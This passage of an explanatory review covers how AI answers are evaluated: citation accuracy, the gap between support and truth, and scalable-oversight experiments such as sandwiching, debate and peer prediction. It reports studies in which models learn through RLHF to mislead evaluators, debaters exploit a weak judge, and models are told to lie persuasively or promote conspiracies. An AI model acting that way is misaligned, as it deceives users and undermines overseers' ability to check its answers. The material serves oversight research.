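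According to the same account, most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. The version published in *Nature Communications*, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds that doctors' independent assessments support the results. The models are now old, and newer ones should do better, but the study showed that a working link is weak evidence that an answer has support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions that a list of sources tends to merge: whether each source is real, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and whether it suits the user's needs, given its date, the type of study and the people studied.

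### Citations in research reports

Deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports, still fail on the first two questions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. It argues that tests of citation support overestimate reliability because they assume the addresses exist.

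How much tests overestimate citation accuracy depends on how they treat dead links. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 80 support their claims and 10 are invented and lead to dead links. Citation accuracy is 80% if the evaluator counts the invented citations as failures, but 89% if they are dropped as unreadable.

Estimates of how well citations support answers also vary widely. In one test that the same paper describes, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so their results aren't directly comparable.

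*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared reports by 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether those pages supported the facts in the reports. Models consistently did well on the first two, but support for the facts was the weakest measure for every provider. More searching made support worse and left the other two measures about the same. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject could easily miss that the pages don't support the facts.

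The choice of scale can also change the verdict on a report. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and source 1 for full support, 0 for partial and −1 for none, then reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. It judges each source separately, so in the Marrow Bridge answer the newspaper and the biography would each score 0, although together they fully support the sentence. The average would be 0 and the full-support rate 25%, compared with Liu and colleagues' precision of 75%.

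Many of these systems divide the work between several models, which makes errors harder to trace. One model may plan the search, others may write short research notes, and another may turn the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), raters checked sentences from the final report against the plan, the notes and a list of verified web addresses. Each note has its own reference numbers, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another, and the writing model can mix them up. The check can show whether the report is faithful to the notes, but if a note misstates what a web page says, a sentence can be faithful to the note even though the page doesn't support it.

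### Support is not truth

Even a perfect check of citations would leave the more basic problem that an answer can be false even though its source supports it, or true without that support. Three of the examples below come from GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | People use all of their brain (an article debunking the 10% myth) | Drinking Red Bull gives you wings (a page quoting its slogan) |
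| **Not supported** | The Marrow Bridge replaced a ferry (a web page that doesn't mention one) | The lines on your palm mean you are a heartless pig (a joke article, which raters rejected) |

An evaluator who checks only whether the evidence supports an answer accepts everything in the top row and rejects everything in the bottom row. These verdicts are wrong for supported answers that are false (top right) and unsupported answers that are true (bottom left), and right in the other two cells.

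Menick and colleagues collected two sets of ratings for GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA. In one set, raters saw each answer with its quotations and judged whether it was plausible and supported. In the other, they saw the answer without its quotations, beside the test's lists of true and false answers, and judged whether it was truthful. Raters marked 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also supported, 36.9% of all answers were supported but false. That is at least 62% of the answers rated plausible and supported.

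That rate applies to questions chosen to attract false answers, and it would be much lower on ordinary ones. The failure is still surprising, because the instructions told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Their comments suggest that they recognised the problem. In one case, GopherCite answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotation supported the answer, and the raters gave the answer credit.

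The format also makes some true answers hard to give, because a model that must quote a source may have nothing to quote. Pages that repeat Red Bull's slogan are easy to find, but few pages explain that the drink doesn't give people wings. Menick and colleagues give another example, that no American president was ever an AI researcher. Proving this would require a list of every president's occupations.

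WebGPT did better on the same test, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. All three sizes of WebGPT beat GPT-3 without a browser. Nakano and colleagues attribute this partly to Bing's filtering and partly to their instructions, which asked for trustworthy sources. GopherCite accepted documents from anywhere. The two systems differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the instructions helped. One of WebGPT's false answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

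Results from ALCE show the same gap between support and correctness without any trick questions. The researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each of 1,000 ambiguous factual questions, then kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised average citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, which made the answers easier to verify. It did not make them more correct, as the share of the expected short answers that appeared in them barely moved, from 40.4% to 40.2%.

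### Cherry-picked and outdated sources

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that, by rewarding convincing evidence, their procedure encourages models to pick references that persuade raters even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. For example, a model might quote a real study exactly, and the quotation might fully support its answer, but the model might leave out several studies that failed to replicate the result.

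GopherCite's training made this especially hard to detect. The raters and the model that predicted their preferences received only the chosen quotation, so neither could account for a qualification in the next paragraph of the document.

Generating many answers and keeping the most convincing one also makes a false answer more likely to convince a rater. Suppose a model tends to give a false answer, and each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a quotation that would convince a rater. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is 96%. Real attempts share many of the same documents, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Menick and colleagues suggest adding an opponent that looks for evidence against the claim, which would help if it can find the studies the first model left out.

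Old sources cause a different kind of error. If the Marrow Bridge closed in 2019, a page from 2015 still supports the claim that it is open. The time t in the AIS definition fixes what the statement means but doesn't require the source to be recent. ALCE checks answers to two of its three question sets against a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which can't support a correct statement about a later event.

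Raters may also be told to ignore whether an answer is out of date. In WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers, an answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current president. This was fair to old Reddit posts, but a user asking today would want only the current president's name.

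### Citations added after the answer

A model can also write its answer first and look for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer from memory, then using a search program to attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall, which measures how well the citations support the answer, was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT read five passages before writing. The answers from memory still contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% in answers written after reading the passages.

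The experiment probably makes adding citations later look weaker than it is, because the search program chose a single 100-word passage for each sentence and never revised the sentence to fit. A better system could search again or withdraw a claim it couldn't support. It would also have to look for evidence against the claim, since searching for passages that match a sentence tends to find pages that agree with it.

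GopherCite falls between the two methods. It read retrieved documents before answering, but wrote its answer before choosing the quotation. Menick and colleagues say that the quotation may not be the reason the model gave that answer. This matters little to a grader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because good evidence supports a claim equally well whenever the model finds it. It matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer, because correcting the source may not fix the model's answers if the citation played no part in producing the claim.

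### What a visible source makes possible

The best defence of citations is that they make errors easier to find. The *Fahrenheit 451* answer passed the evidence check, but anyone who saw the title beside it could tell that the claim came from a novel. Without the citation, a reader who didn't know the book would have had no sign of this. A reader who sees that the Marrow Bridge's record comes from the town's website can treat it as local promotion and look for a better source.

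Some professionals use citations this way. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor chose Perplexity because it gives its sources. Others checked the reliability and methods of the cited sources. The doctors also said that checking references made them feel secure. That feeling is justified only if the check can reveal the kind of error that is present, and even a careful reading of a cited study won't reveal contrary studies that the model omitted.

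Most people who ask a chatbot a medical question have less time and training than a doctor, and many can't get past a journal's paywall. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people may trust them without opening any links. Exact quotations make answers easier to check, but readers still have to judge the source. Only experiments can show whether retrieved passages help people reach better verdicts.

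## Experiments with evaluators who cannot check the answer

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it is. This does little harm while the evaluator knows more than the model, since many false answers then sound wrong. Once the model knows more, the evaluator's approval may depend on persuasiveness instead of truth, and training a model on that approval may make its answers more persuasive without making them more accurate.

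Models can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the effect.

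To count evaluators' mistakes, researchers choose questions whose answers they know and make sure the evaluator lacks something needed to check those answers, such as a text, enough time or training in the subject. The evaluator is then in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any human expert, but the researchers can still tell whether the evaluator's verdicts are right. Research on supervising such models is called scalable oversight.

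Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Researchers either hide the story from evaluators or give them too little time to read it. With GPQA, a test from 2023, evaluators lack expertise rather than access to a text. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and the answers are hard to find online, so non-specialists can't easily check them even with a web browser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got less than 40% of the questions right.

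### Explanations and retrieved passages

An evaluator who lacks the facts could read either the evidence or a model's explanation of it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two aids with 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia and made deliberately hard to judge. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with a short explanation. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had read the same passages, and 78% of its verdicts were right.

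People correctly judged 59% of the claims without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. Explanations look better on these averages, but the results change when the claims are separated by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
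|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Common reasons they gave were that the explanation looked convincing and that they knew nothing about the subject. Adding the passages raised accuracy on these claims from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

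The last group saw ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This greatly reduced over-reliance, but people also benefited much less from correct explanations because they had to choose a side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as ranking him third when it argued for the claim, and fifth, the correct rank, when it argued against it. A reader without the passages could not tell which citation to believe.

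Explanations lead to higher average accuracy than passages only if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If it is right with probability p, the table gives an accuracy of 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) for explanations and 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p) for passages. Newer models should be right more often than GPT-3.5 was. If a newer model were right 95% of the time and people trusted it to the same degree, accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with passages, but people shown explanations would still accept about two thirds of its false verdicts.

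### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Si and colleagues' participants could only read what ChatGPT had written, whereas Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants question the model in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with an expert standard.

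Five people worked on each of two tasks. The tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and QuALITY with a five-minute limit, although reading a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot and another 100 alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
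| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the chatbot, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot scored about ten points higher than the chatbot did alone, so they were not just copying it. They asked it for quotations they could find in the story, or asked it separately whether each answer option was true or false, restarting the conversation between questions. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic.

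The participants couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong. On MMLU, the chatbot raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%. When the researchers pooled the participants' answers, weighted by confidence, 84 of the 100 pooled answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. That implies that 16 of the 22 wrong answers had maximum confidence. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and they concluded that the method isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

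The design also made the task easier than real oversight. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which a real evaluator would not, although their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. The researchers excluded one participant from each task for scoring far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but excluding the best performers also makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless.

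### Training a model on approval

Bowman and colleagues kept their model fixed during the experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on signals meant to predict human approval, then measured whether approval and correctness rose together. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on human judgments.

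For the reading task, 35 experienced readers judged answers to QuALITY questions with two options. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. For 250 questions, each group judged answers from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

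| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen a clear improvement, even though the model was no better at its task. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The evaluators had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

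The cause seems to be the reward signal rather than training in general. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models were small, and the researchers did not test whether more time would have restored the evaluators' accuracy. The programming signal was also only a substitute for human approval. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because the students relied on simple tests. The signal's correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one student's verdicts and another's. But the time limits were fairly realistic, as some of the crowdworkers described earlier probably spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers.

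### Debate and consultancy

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study heard only one side. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either of them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent can point out whatever the liar leaves out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. In most studies the consultant has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

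Khan and colleagues tested both methods on science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judges were told to trust only those. They chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. After training and screening, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the arguments and, in a separate test, acted as the judge.

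| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human score without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered well over half of the accuracy the model had lost by not seeing the text.

The researchers read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an earlier experiment with human consultants. In 67% of the debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly, which a better debater could avoid.

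Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model found most convincing. Verdicts became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is strong evidence for debate, because it suggests that pressure to win approval can favor the truth when there is an opponent.

But selecting among finished arguments applies weaker pressure than training does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on training debaters, which has had mixed results. In one experiment, training debaters against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy. In another, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

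### When the judge can see everything

A judge who can't see the story depends on the debaters for every fact about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge lacks ability instead of information, using language models as judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

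Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but its results were mixed when compared with a judge answering alone. On tasks with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but giving the judge the text helped more. On text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was the same model as the debaters.

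Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that beating consultancy may not mean much, because the consultant argues for a false answer half the time. When they counted only cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, the consultant was right on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%. The judges believed these consultants about equally whether the consultants were right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

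Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit from debate in earlier trials where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, answer exam questions. In an informal trial on GPQA, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case.

More recent models have done better, but not consistently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and another acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, there was no critic and the first model defended its own solution, so it did not have to argue for an answer it had not chosen. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The last column shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 in sorting right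 solutions from wrong ones.

| Debaters (share of tasks they solve) | Judge (share it solves) | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | Programming | 1.4 points, could be chance |
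| Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | Programming | −0.2 points, could be chance |

In the three successful pairs, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of only summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was involved. The debaters' lead over the judge in solving problems does not explain which pairs succeeded, since it was about nine points in both the third row and the fourth.

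Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Their tasks also suit a critic unusually well, because a critic can name an input on which a program fails and the judge can work through that case. Few historical or medical claims can be tested this way. When debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

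### People judging unfamiliar science

Human judges did better than model judges under every method in Khan and colleagues' study, so failures with model judges may not carry over to people. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s supported exploratory research or restricted an existing market. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text and no program to verify quotations. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

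Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages fit a debate group of 92 people (38 right before, 53 after) and a consultancy group of 80 (41 right before, 39 after). The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but that group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The final gap of about nine points between the groups could be chance in samples of this size. The debate group's final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

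Combining several people's judgments helped more than having them discuss the debate in a group, which added nothing. A vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. More confident people were also somewhat more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident afterwards.

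Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Apart from Gemma, these judges already knew most of the answers, so we can learn little from the results about judges who don't know the subject.

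### Whether a hidden passage can stand in for missing expertise

Hiding a passage is practical because the right answer is clear and the judge can't ignore the debate and answer from memory, which Khan and colleagues suspect happens when nothing is hidden. They also chose QuALITY because models can argue well for its wrong answers. On many other tests, a model told to defend a false answer often concedes, which makes the judge's task too easy. Models trained to be honest may be worse at lying than a deceptive model would be, so even the results on QuALITY could be optimistic.

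The main weakness is that a quotation can give the judge a missing passage but not the expertise to interpret it. Suppose two debaters disagree about when the Marrow Bridge opened, and the judge can't see the town's archive. One verified sentence from a report of the opening ceremony settles the matter, and any reader can understand it. But if they disagree about whether the bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, the judge could read all the engineer's calculations and still not know which debater had interpreted them correctly.

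Experiments with hidden passages therefore show how well a method reveals evidence, but not whether the evaluator could understand more difficult evidence. Elasky and colleagues similarly note that debate's advantage over consultancy on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did best when they simply read the text, which also suggests that much of the benefit came from recovering information the researchers had hidden.

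Verified quotations give the judge a further advantage that is rare outside the laboratory. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. In their experiments, model judges were less accurate when shown only the arguments, and more accurate when shown only the quotations, than when shown both. A short story also contains nearly all the evidence needed to answer questions about it, whereas a medical question may depend on hundreds of papers that contradict one another.

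A time limit is a reasonable model of today's hurried raters but a poor model of missing expertise, because a rater who runs out of time could finish checking later. The questions in GPQA and those used by Carro and colleagues come closer to modeling missing expertise. But specialists also miss many errors in their own fields, so evaluators don't divide neatly into experts who can check an answer and lay people who can't.

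These experiments also don't show what happens as the gap in ability grows. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found that model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, and proposed using peer prediction instead.

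## Scoring answers when nobody holds the correct one

Debate still depends on a judge who can tell a sound objection from an unsound one. Some questions have no such judge, no reference answer and no document to check against. For these, an evaluator can look for indirect signs, such as whether one model's answer helps predict another's, or whether a model contradicts itself.

### How peer prediction works

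Researchers who study incentives developed peer prediction to get honest reports from people when nobody could check them. Qiu and colleagues apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and each takes a turn as the source, which here means the model being scored and not a document. Another model's answer is the target. A third model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first from the question alone and then after reading the source's answer as well. The score is:

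source's score = log Pr(target given source) − log Pr(target)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source scores about −0.69. A program repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results. The expert never judges whether an answer is right.

For a long answer, the method uses the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact text, including its reasoning. The expert first sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how the two tend to differ. The method relies on the fact that someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip, while someone who can't solve it is poor at predicting a correct solution.

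### What the honesty theorem promises

Suppose each model privately arrives at an answer and can report that answer or a different one. The first theorem assumes that all the models and experts assign the same probability to each combination of private answers. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by being the only one to change its report. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

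The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one answer from another. When every model answers honestly, a model's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the other models' answers. Altering an answer by a fixed rule can't increase this quantity, though it may reduce it.

However, other strategies may score as well as honesty. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, no information would be lost and the scores would be the same. The theorem also doesn't cover several models changing their reports together. And it concerns honesty rather than truthfulness, since a model that reports a false answer it believes is following the honest strategy.

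Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and their second theorem relaxes it. Beliefs may differ if they are drawn independently from one population and the variation is limited. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy, provided there are enough participants and experts. For a question with four options, and with both of the theorem's limits on variation set to 1, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts as enough to keep a model's gain from lying to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Smaller groups may work too, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, some of which used four participants and one expert.

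### Results with very weak experts

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In one series, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The separation improved as the expert became weaker relative to the participants. At the widest gap, the participants had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 200 times the expert's 135 million. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert relies heavily on the source's answer, which a capable expert hardly needs, so a misleading answer damages the weak expert's prediction more.

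The scores also worked as a training signal. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. With the 135-million-parameter expert, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did better than when a judge 50 times larger than the expert supplied the reward.

Results on single questions were less decisive. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from a setup in which the expert model was larger than the participants, so making the participants much larger than the expert isn't always best.

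Identifying correct answers is a different task from identifying deceptive models. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correctness when the participating models ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model asked to judge directly |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
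| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong label. That doesn't explain the negative correlations, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. On this evidence, peer prediction is least reliable for the factual questions that people often ask chatbots.

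### When models share a mistake

Suppose four models are asked whether the Marrow Bridge was once the longest in the country. Three have learned from the town's web page and say yes, and the fourth correctly says no. The expert first gives each answer a 50% probability, then, after reading one model's answer, an 80% probability that another model agrees with it. Each agreement therefore scores 0.47 and each disagreement scores −0.92. The three mistaken models average about 0.01, while the correct one averages −0.92. All four are honest, so the theorem holds, but the false answer scores higher.

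Qiu and colleagues saw something similar with deliberate falsehoods. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method also worked in a group drawn from three different model families, so it doesn't just reward resemblance. But the deceptive models had been told to lie, each in its own way, which is easier to catch than a misconception they all learned from the same web pages.

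*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong option, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers to choose from, so models may make the same mistake less often when they write their own answers.

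### Checking for contradictions

Another approach is to ask one model several related questions whose true answers must obey a known rule, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

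Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested against four rules. The last two columns give the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | For example, a sprint record never gets slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
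| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. For Bayes' rule, the researchers take the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as strong, while the negation check requires a gap of more than 0.2.

These checks also work on systems that no person can outplay. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is ruled out, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Yet the superhuman program Leela Chess Zero sometimes evaluated the two versions very differently. On its scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of 200,000 positions. In a legal test, GPT-3.5 denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse.

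Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and Bayes checks perfectly. A model can also improve on one check without improving on the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%.

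### Semantic entropy

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question repeatedly. Different wordings of the same answer shouldn't count as disagreement, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides. If p is the share of answers in each group, then in the simplest version:

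semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

The result is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as their meanings vary more. Here are four possible sets of ten answers to the question "When did the Marrow Bridge open?"

| Ten replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 1931 (correct) | 0 |
| Seven say 1931, two 1913, one 1935 | 0.80 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| All say 1913 (wrong) | 0 |

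The last row shows the method's main limitation. Farquhar and colleagues say that it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently. They designed it for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a different one on the next.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping can also go wrong, as in one case where the method treated a model as uncertain because some replies gave a full date and others only the year.

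For biographies, the researchers split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. This method needs no search engine, so it could flag a doubtful claim that no web page covers.

The models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and the method may catch a smaller share of newer models' errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but at least as many errors that they repeat every time. All four types of detector it tested struggled with the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal state helped because the two models often made different mistakes, but this can't be relied on when both make the same mistake.

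### Screening answers to unsolved questions

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested models on questions that nobody appears to have answered. They began with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept 500 that were at least two years old, popular, clear and difficult. Most were scientific or technical.

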